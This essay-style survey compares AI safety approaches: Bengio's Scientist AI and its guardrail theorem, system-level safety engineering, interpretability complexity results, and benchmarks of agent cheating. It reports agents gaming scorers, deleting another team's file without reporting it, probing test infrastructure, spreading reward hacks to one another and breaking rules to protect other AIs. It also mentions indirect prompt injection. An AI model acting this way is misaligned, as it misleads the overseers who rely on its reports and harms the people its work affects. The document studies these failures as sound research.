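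Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by never rewarding the central model for outcomes. Most training text consists of things people said, some of them false and many said for a purpose, so their design, the *Scientist AI*, first converts each item into one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when. For example, "Room 12 is empty" becomes "the night nurse wrote at 03:04 that room 12 is empty", which is true even if someone is in the room.

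Few records count as facts, so the predictor would get little training in judging them. A component called the Explainer makes up for this by proposing hidden causes for each record, which must include any claim the record makes. To account for the nurse's note, the predictor must assign a probability to "room 12 is empty", alongside rival explanations such as "the nurse did not look". Users later ask questions in the factual form and get the probability that something is true, rather than the words a person would have written.

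The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that Bayes' rule gives to a statement in the light of all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the labelled dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior might, for instance, favour simpler causal theories of the world. Nobody can compute the posterior P_n exactly, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it. Training reduces a penalty J(Q), which is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every question.

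The difference from ordinary text prediction is clear when the people in the data are careless. Suppose 30% of rooms are occupied, and a tired nurse writes "empty" for 95% of the empty rooms and 60% of the occupied ones. A model that imitates the nurse's notes will write "empty" about 85% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845). Given one such note, the posterior probability that the room is occupied is still about 21% (0.18 / 0.845).

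Bengio and colleagues call a predictor of this kind honest, meaning that its answers are calibrated and do not depend on what anyone will do with them. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

Engineers must also not reward, rank or select a predictor based on what its answers cause once it is deployed. This rules out choosing between saved versions by comparing their errors after release. Engineers may still record what happened and add it to the dataset for a later model. The predictor can also learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as its training doesn't favor some effects over others.

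The paper makes this requirement precise through symmetry. Some swaps of future events leave the past alone and preserve the prior, such as exchanging heads and tails on every future coin toss. For any such swap, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, with announced predictions influencing each step. If left and right are interchangeable, a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

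Finally, ordinary program code checks each answer before release. People first define a harmful event, H. The code uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H, p, with and without the answer's release, then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If release would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the code withholds the answer. For example, if the chance of H is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 1 in 500 with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer. The same check could block dangerous actions by an untrusted AI agent.

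In 2024, Bengio and several colleagues published an earlier paper on Bayesian guardrails, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It bounds the chance of harm under the true but unknown theory of the world by searching for theories that are both pessimistic and plausible. Suppose a theory with 90% of the posterior probability puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, while a rival with 10% puts it at 20%. The average is about 2%, but a cautious guardrail would act on the 20%. These bounds deal with uncertainty about the world and assume that the posterior is already available. The 2026 theorem concerns whether training might produce a network that departs from the posterior in a dangerous way.

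### The theorem

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering anything. The posterior P_n supplies the probabilities for this test. Because training involves chance, such as random starting weights, it can end in many different predictors. Let ν_t(dangerous) be the probability that the predictor at training step t is dangerous. Now sort all possible predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that the members of each band have nearly the same penalty J. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step

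ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random starting weights. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among equally accurate ones and training does not concentrate on them.

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over bands. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000.

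The inequality itself assumes only that a finite C_bad exists for the chosen H, A_safe and band width, and that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. The wider safety case needs more:

- R_shell is tiny for the harm in question.
- C_bad is modest. The reason to expect this is that training ignores consequences, so nothing in it points directly towards the dangerous predictors.
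- The penalty J has its only minimum at the posterior, and nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events after deployment.
- The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. This does not follow from checking single answers, since many acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result.
- The code around the predictor chooses what to release by explicit criteria that people audit.

Why should dangerous predictors be rare? Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many errors in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

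0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used the board game Go as an example. If one move in 100 is good, a player who picks 100 moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of getting them all right.

These tiny numbers depend on errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume and which Bengio and colleagues use only to give a sense of scale. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors in a band treat patients' jokes about dying as a sign of good spirits, and each of the 10,000 turns involves such a joke. Those predictors would then make the error on every turn, and the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect a misunderstanding on that scale to conflict with paraphrases and related statements elsewhere in the data, which would raise the penalty. That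 is plausible for a crude misunderstanding but less so for a subtle one.

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would prove little. A weaker result does not need the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power Q approaches P_n, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system is safe in the limit. That result does not show that a network trained with finite computing power is safe.

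### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only the risk that a predictor develops something like hidden goals. It does not cover ordinary mistakes that need no coordination. If a single wrong answer about a drug dose can kill a patient, the argument from rarity does not help, because single errors are not rare. The theorem also does not cover misuse, such as a person asking an honest predictor for help with an attack.

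The theorem also doesn't account for gaps in the data, because it measures danger by the posterior, not by the true state of the world. If no record mentions that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the posterior may rate mixing them as safe, and so would a perfect predictor. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would often be false in an emergency ward.

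The safety case also depends on labelling text, for which there is no finished method. The paper states what the labelling must achieve but gives no algorithm. A labeller that marked a confident falsehood as a measurement would pass it to the predictor as fact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

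### Imitated drives

A common objection is that ordinary language models begin as pure predictors and still pick up worrying behaviour. People want to stay alive, protect their friends and get their way, and these desires are common in their writing. A network that predicts this writing well may reproduce those drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain *peer preservation*, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. Such behaviour is hard to explain as a way of achieving the user's goal.

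Bengio accepts this, which is why his design labels claims. It treats a text in which somebody begs not to be switched off as evidence about that person, to be explained like any other record. His position is therefore narrower than "prediction is safe", and today's language models would not meet his conditions even before reinforcement learning.

The reply works only if "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network. A predictor might learn to treat it as "an expert would say X", and its answers would look the same on most questions. Bengio named this kind of drift when asked at his talk which part of the programme would be hardest. He thinks it unlikely but can't rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the predictor's use of words with that of a normal language model. The broader problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is getting a model to report what it represents internally.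 Bengio and colleagues say they have solved it only in part, because a network may hold information that never appears in words.

### From predictor to agent

A predictor without goals can easily become part of a system that has them. A few lines of code could use it to estimate how likely each action open to the robot is to complete the delivery, and then carry out the action with the highest estimate. The resulting system is an agent, and it becomes more capable as the predictor improves.

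Bengio and colleagues answer that such an agent's goals are written in code that people can read and audit, with the guardrail in between. They say their theorem does not cover the safety of agents, but in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that similar mathematics could give an agent the same kind of guarantee. However, such an agent would search for actions that score well, and searching over many actions tends to find ones whose danger the predictor underestimates. Bengio proposes training the agent and its guardrail together as one model so that neither has an incentive to fool the other.

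The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have defended a related kind of agent, the *language agent*, which wraps a language model in a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. They argue that this is safer than an agent trained by reinforcement learning because people can state its goal in English, instead of trying to convey it through rewards, and can read its plans. Their argument is strongest if the language model has no other goals. It has become weaker now that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning.

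### How different is reinforcement learning?

Some critics doubt that prediction and reward are distinct enough to support the argument. An engineer can rewrite next-word prediction as reinforcement learning by treating each word as an action and rewarding the network for the probability it gave to the correct word. A team can also train an agent by reinforcement learning, record its behaviour, and train a second network only to predict the recordings. The second network never receives a reward, but if the agent learned to cheat the scanner, the second network will learn to cheat it too.

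Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, keeps the distinction between reinforcement learning and training on text by whether the system has to explore. In typical reinforcement learning, as he defines it, some outputs are better than others but nobody can say what the ideal output would have been, so the system has to try different ones. A language model trained only on text learns from the correct next word, so it doesn't need to explore. People can therefore guess that it will continue a familiar kind of prompt roughly as a person would, but they can't guess the next move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, by reading its code. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI built mainly around reinforcement learning, as he takes the brain to be, would need its own safety methods, and that those developed for language models may not work for it.

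Training methods that involve no exploration may also make models less faithful to their tasks. One is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as better. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how far models silently depart from the task they have been given. In a controlled run, fine-tuning on example answers increased this departure by 8.7 percentage points, and DPO added another 11.5. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had mixed and modest effects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors through the same stages and attributes them to both DPO and reinforcement learning, with increases of up to 13.7 times.

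DPO uses fixed data, as Bengio's design does, but it trains the model to produce the answers people preferred. If these results hold up, safety depends on what the model learns to match as well as on avoiding exploration, and a record of human approval is a poor substitute for a record of facts. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. Doing so would require training models by several methods on identical examples.

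### Will it arrive in time?

Wiblin reports that some critics argue the Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. If a model trained without reinforcement learning has to be much larger or more capable to be equally useful, that may also undo some of the safety gained by giving up reinforcement learning.

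Bengio replied that most of the existing components carry over, including transformers, the usual optimisation methods and much of the training data, but that the format of the data and the training objective change. He expects better performance on unfamiliar problems because the predictor has to learn causes. Wiblin asked why the companies weren't already investing in it. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

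LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave like the Scientist AI. Fine-tuning would be much quicker and could show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability, but the fine-tuned models would not have the mathematical guarantees.

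## The case that safety belongs to particular systems and their use

A hospital could use an honest predictor to warn nurses which patients are likely to fall, or to choose which patients to send home early. The second use could kill someone even if the predictor works as its designers intended. Many safety engineers therefore think that only a particular system doing a particular job can be judged safe or unsafe. On this view, the form of the model and the method of training are two of many things to check.

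### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors define safety in terms of harm. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), risk depends on how often a system causes harm and how severe the harm is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. A model's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine its risk. If the hospital robot wrongly decides to enter a room once in every 1,000 decisions and makes 200 decisions a day on a ward, it will disturb a patient about every five days. In a wing of storerooms, the same model will disturb nobody. The tolerable level of risk also varies, even between military and commercial use of the same aircraft.

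McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this traditional kind of assessment *downstream*. An engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and works back to its possible causes. The result is usually a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated job in a stated environment. Developers of large language models mostly do *upstream* assessment, in which they examine the model before anyone knows how people will use it, for example by testing whether it could help someone build a weapon.

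For example, a humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and a factory, even if the robot and its machine learning paradigm are the same. In the care home it works beside frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

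A car industry standard allows engineers to assess a component once, as a "safety element out of context", and reuse the result, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. Covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

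Judging each system separately can miss failures that the systems share. A *common mode failure* occurs when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. If 500 hospitals build on one language model, each could write a careful safety case and still miss that all 500 would fail on the same day. McDermid and colleagues want upstream and downstream assessment to inform each other, and the risk of common mode failure is a good reason to do both.

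### Facts the model cannot see

The best-known version of the argument concerns deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a language model could refuse to write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a link to the details, just as an ordinary email might. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

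They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. These requests don't require a *jailbreak*, a trick that makes a model break its rules, because the rules allow them.

The previous two positions don't solve this problem, because making a model readable or honest doesn't supply a fact missing from the input, such as where the link leads. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also look for suspicious accounts, which is easier than judging single requests because an account may have made hundreds of them.

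The title of their essay claims more than the argument supports, however, and they allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that developers may reasonably block all nude images, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. The real issue is how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent. Let p be the share of malicious requests of some kind, H the harm from fulfilling one, and B the benefit of fulfilling an ordinary one. If the model can't tell them apart, refusing them all is worthwhile when

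p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one request in 1,000 for a persuasive email is for phishing, refusing them all makes sense only if a phishing email does more than 999 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. Nobody would run an email assistant that refused every such request. Detailed instructions for growing a deadly virus, however, could lead to millions of deaths, and few people have an innocent need for them. The model is a sensible place for that safeguard, because one change protects every product built on it. Safety is therefore sometimes a property of the model, in the limited sense that changing the model is sometimes the best way to achieve it.

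The argument about missing context has also weakened since 2024, at least for agents. An agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it can see what the link in the email does. But a careful attacker can still split the job among separate agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The argument also has little bearing on transparency or verifiability, because a person can read a rule list, or prove something about it, without knowing who will use it.

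### Traits that an engineer can add to almost any paradigm

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues survey the characteristics of AI systems that matter for accidents, leaving misuse aside. Many of these characteristics are shared across paradigms, as the hospital's decision tree shows.

One characteristic is *persistence*, or running for a long time without a reset. Persistence gives parts more time to fail and gives a system time to carry out long-term strategies that its operator has overlooked. A decision tree in a robot that runs for months is persistent, while a chatbot that resets for every conversation is not, even though the chatbot's model is millions of times larger.

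Another is access to the system's own reward or code. This can be a problem outside reinforcement learning too. Suppose the hospital retrains its tree every night on a log that the robot writes. If the robot's sensors miss sleeping patients, the log will show no disturbance in their rooms, and the next tree will send the robot in more often. Feedback can also reach a system in ways nobody planned. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that happens to bring a system more computing power, which improves its score and so reinforces acquiring resources.

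An operator's ability to intervene depends partly on whether the system has a stop button. The need for a backup depends on whether people rely on the system to prevent harm, as they would with a decision tree that releases fire doors but not with a language model that drafts the hospital newsletter. The survey also warns that a late change can make all earlier validation useless, as when a supplier updates a model the night before it goes into use.

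These characteristics are more common in some paradigms than in others. A robot that keeps learning by reinforcement while it works must have a reward signal, which it might learn to manipulate, but a fixed rule list has no such signal unless somebody adds one. The survey lists the characteristics that can vary but does not measure how often they do.

### Twenty language models on one test

If safety depends mainly on the particular system, systems from one paradigm should differ widely on the same test. Results published by the testing company Gray Swan in December 2026 allow a check. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 language models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.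 Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
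| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate is hard to predict even from the company and the paradigm together. Small differences between models aren't meaningful, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

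A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the original instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Stricter instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without changing the models' weights. However, a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

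Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as cheating. In a very small experiment described in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and didn't mention this in its final answers. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the program in any of five attempts, and lost. OpenAI trains the model to use tools, so the first result may partly reflect a vague instruction.

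### The same model, alone and in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how agents worked together. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

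The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, but the budget pays for only 14 treatments. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

A single agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. A second task asked for a program that recommends 50 out of 90 news articles, half of which were false, including most of the popular ones. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team scored below or above the single agent.

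| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest drop on the news article task and the largest on the other, so someone who tested it only on news articles would have thought it safe to use in teams.

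Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records and see which patients it was sending home. Statistically, whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounts for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. These percentages reflect correlations, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a coder who had authority to change any file.

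They also estimated how much of the variation in safety scores came from the model and how much from the arrangement. On the sepsis task, the choice of model accounted for 5% and the arrangement for 16%. On the news task, the model accounted for 24% and the arrangement for 6%. So which mattered more depended on the task, even within a single study. All five models are Claude models, so the shares would probably change again with models from other companies. The calculation also treats the two effects as separate, although working in a team lowered Mythos Preview's score by 59 points and Sonnet 4.6's by only one on the same task. That difference comes from the combination of model and arrangement.

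Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if that cheat was labelled "accepted". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A low score for an agent tested alone may therefore be weak evidence of how a thousand copies of it would behave when they share their work.

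### A wide spread can hide a real difference

These results show that a paradigm does not determine a system's cheating rate, though it may still affect it. The rates below are invented. "High" and "low" describe how much work the developer put into safety.

| | Paradigm A | Paradigm B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 2% (high) | 12% (high) |
| System 2 | 10% (high) | 24% (low) |
| System 3 | 20% (low) | 36% (low) |
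| System 4 | 48% (low) | 56% (low) |
| Average | 20% | 32% |

Cheating rates span 46 points within A and 44 within B, while the averages are only 12 points apart. The paradigm accounts for 11% of the variation, measured by squared distances from the overall average. Yet when each system in A is compared with each in B, the one from A cheats less in 12 of the 16 pairs. A buyer who knows only the paradigm should choose A, but a buyer who can test each system should rely mainly on the tests, since the best system in B is much safer than the worst in A.

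The 12-point gap could also be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide these eight rates into two groups of four, and 28 of them produce a gap at least as large in either direction. When rates vary this much, four systems per paradigm are too few to show whether the paradigms differ.

Even a gap too large to be luck might not come from the paradigm. Half of A's developers put a lot of work into safety, but only one of B's did. The gap is 6 points among the high-effort systems and about 5 among the low-effort ones, so more than half of the original difference comes from effort. Whether a fair comparison should remove that part depends on why the effort differs. It should if A's developers simply have more money. But if people find and fix more faults in A's models because the models are easy to read, the extra effort is one of A's advantages. Rudin's experience with the New York power grid,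 where readable models helped her team repair the data, would be an example.

Training data can also confound comparisons between paradigms. An ILP program might learn from 100 cases that a nurse has checked, while a language model might learn from a large part of the internet, including many accounts of people cheating. A difference between the two could come from the checking rather than from the paradigm. Capability matters too, and it can make cheating more or less likely. A weak model may miss a shortcut that a strong one would exploit, or it may cheat because it can't do the task honestly.

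The choice of task may be the hardest confounder to remove. A decision tree would score a perfect 0% on Gray Swan's test because it can't delete a file or do anything else the scenarios require. Researchers could choose a task that both paradigms can do, such as predicting loan defaults from a table, but a language model has little opportunity to cheat on that task. All 20 models in Gray Swan's test are language models. Few other paradigms have any system that can take an instruction in plain English and carry out a long programming job, so researchers lack a comparison for the work in which cheating matters most.

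## Transparency: can people still read the model when it is large?

Transparency allows a fairer comparison between paradigms than cheating does, because people can try to read any model, whereas a decision tree can't cheat at a programming job. The hospital robot's three rules fit on a card, and the logic program for the same job is hardly longer. Models in real use are often far larger, and a paradigm that is easy to read in a small example may not be easy to read at that size.

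### Three things people mean by "transparent"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that people often call by the same name. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm, for example whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

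A large decision tree can be transparent in some of these ways and not in others. A balanced tree with a million leaves uses only 20 questions for any one case, and each may be as simple as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. Anyone can retrace a single decision and understand each step, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A person could work through a neural network with five weights by hand in a minute and still have no idea what the weights stand for. Lipton concludes that trees, rule systems and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

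Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, do best on algorithmic transparency. Mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, a guarantee they don't have for deep learning. But the weights are harder to interpret than they look. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. If older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, a model that ignores age may give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader who takes that weight at face value will think the vaccine causes flu.

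Later writers have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. Billa and colleagues apply the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. A transformer with published weights seems to meet that definition, because anyone can check every multiplication, but few people would call it readable.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applies the distinctions to deep RL. It replaces the agent's neural network with a tree that has a small linear formula in each leaf. According to the paper, such a tree remains decomposable however large it grows, but is simulatable only while shallow. Rudin's objection to explanations also applies, since the tree is a second model that may differ from the agent it imitates.

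### How hard is it to explain one decision?

Lipton's definitions depend on what a person finds intuitive or reasonable. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose a measure based on computational complexity instead. They take a precise question about a model's decision and analyze how the worst-case computation needed to answer it grows with the model's size. If the question is easier to answer for one class of models than for another, they call the first class more interpretable with respect to that question.

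The hospital robot's tree is small enough for a person to answer those questions by hand. It keeps the robot out whenever the "do not enter" sign is up, and otherwise lets it in if the room is empty or a delivery is due. If there is no sign, somebody is inside and a delivery is due, the robot enters.

- **Minimum change required:** how few facts would have to differ to reverse the decision? Here the answer is one. Staff could put the sign up or cancel the delivery.
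- **Check sufficient reason:** do certain facts settle the decision, whatever the other facts are? "No sign" and "delivery due" do.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of facts that settles it? Neither of those two facts is enough alone, so the smallest set has two.
- **Count completions:** if only some facts are known, how many combinations of the rest lead to "enter"? If the only known fact is that there is no sign, three of the four combinations do.

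The tree tested whether somebody was inside, but this decision didn't need that test. With no sign and a delivery due, the robot would have entered even if the room had been empty. A nurse who reads the path will see "somebody is inside" as an apparent reason for entering, which makes the robot sound worse than it is. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that a path can contain any number of such redundant tests.

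The table combines results from Barceló and colleagues with those from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on *ensembles*, in which many models vote. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | One decision tree | One linear model | Neural network | Ensemble of trees or of linear models |
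|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | quick | quick | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | quick | quick | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check but may be slow to find. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved the tree results for free binary decision diagrams, a broader class in which separate branches may rejoin.

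Neural networks are worst or joint worst on every question, which agrees with the common view that they are less interpretable. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall. Counting is easy for a tree because one can add up the cases that reach each "enter" leaf, while for a linear model one generally has to consider a huge number of combinations of inputs. But the smallest reason is easy to find for a linear model, because one can add facts, starting with those that count most towards the decision, until the rest can no longer overturn it.

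Finding the smallest reason is hard even for a single tree. A computer can quickly test whether a set of facts is enough to settle the decision, but the number of sets doubles with every extra feature, from about a million for 20 features to about 10^18 for 60. A faster method checks each fact in turn and drops it if the remaining facts still settle the decision. The result contains no unnecessary facts, but it may not be the smallest reason.

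Audemard and colleagues give an example in which dropping unneeded features one at a time leaves a longer reason than necessary. Their tree recognises *Cattleya* orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. For a plant with all four, the tree tests all four, although fragrance and sympodial growth are enough. If someone drops fragrance first, the other three features are still enough, but none of them can then be dropped. The shortcut therefore ends with a reason of three features instead of two.

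A larger tree can have very many sufficient reasons for a single decision. Audemard and colleagues found 482,185,073,664 for how a tree classified one image of a handwritten digit, and some of them had little in common. If a bank's tree behaved like this, the bank could give a rejected applicant a true and complete reason that it had picked from billions, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the facts that appear in every sufficient reason, which a computer can find quickly for a tree. For the orchid, that fact is its sympodial growth.

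Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that some explanations are harder to compute for *decision sets*, which are unordered collections of if-then rules with a default answer, than for trees. A related problem is checking whether a model gives the same answer in every possible case. This only requires looking at the leaves of a tree, but for a decision set one has to find out whether any combination of facts matches none of the rules, which may be no easier when each rule is clear. The robot's logic program has the same structure, since the robot enters if any one of the clauses applies.

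### Readable parts, unreadable whole

The last two columns of the table are identical. On these four questions, a large ensemble of trees is, in the worst case, as hard to explain as a neural network, even though each tree may be readable. XGBoost, which did well in the credit comparisons, produces such ensembles.

Bassan and colleagues prove that ensembles remain hard to explain even if every model in them has a small fixed size, so making the trees smaller doesn't solve the problem. Using fewer trees does help. If each tree has ten leaves, three trees have at most 1,000 combinations of leaves, so a computer can go through them all, but 100 trees have up to 10^100. With linear models, an ensemble of only two is already hard to explain, so an engineer who adds a second model loses the ease of explaining a single one.

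These theorems describe worst cases, and a particular ensemble may be much easier. They also describe how hard the questions are for a computer, not for a person. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy on three of the four questions, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. But a person who can't follow a large model needs a computer to answer questions about it, and the theorems limit which questions the computer can reliably answer.

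### Do readable models help people find mistakes?

People who want readable models for safety usually expect them to make errors easier to catch, but many user studies don't test this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), for instance, asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The answers show whether people can follow a formula, but someone can do that perfectly without noticing that the formula is wrong.

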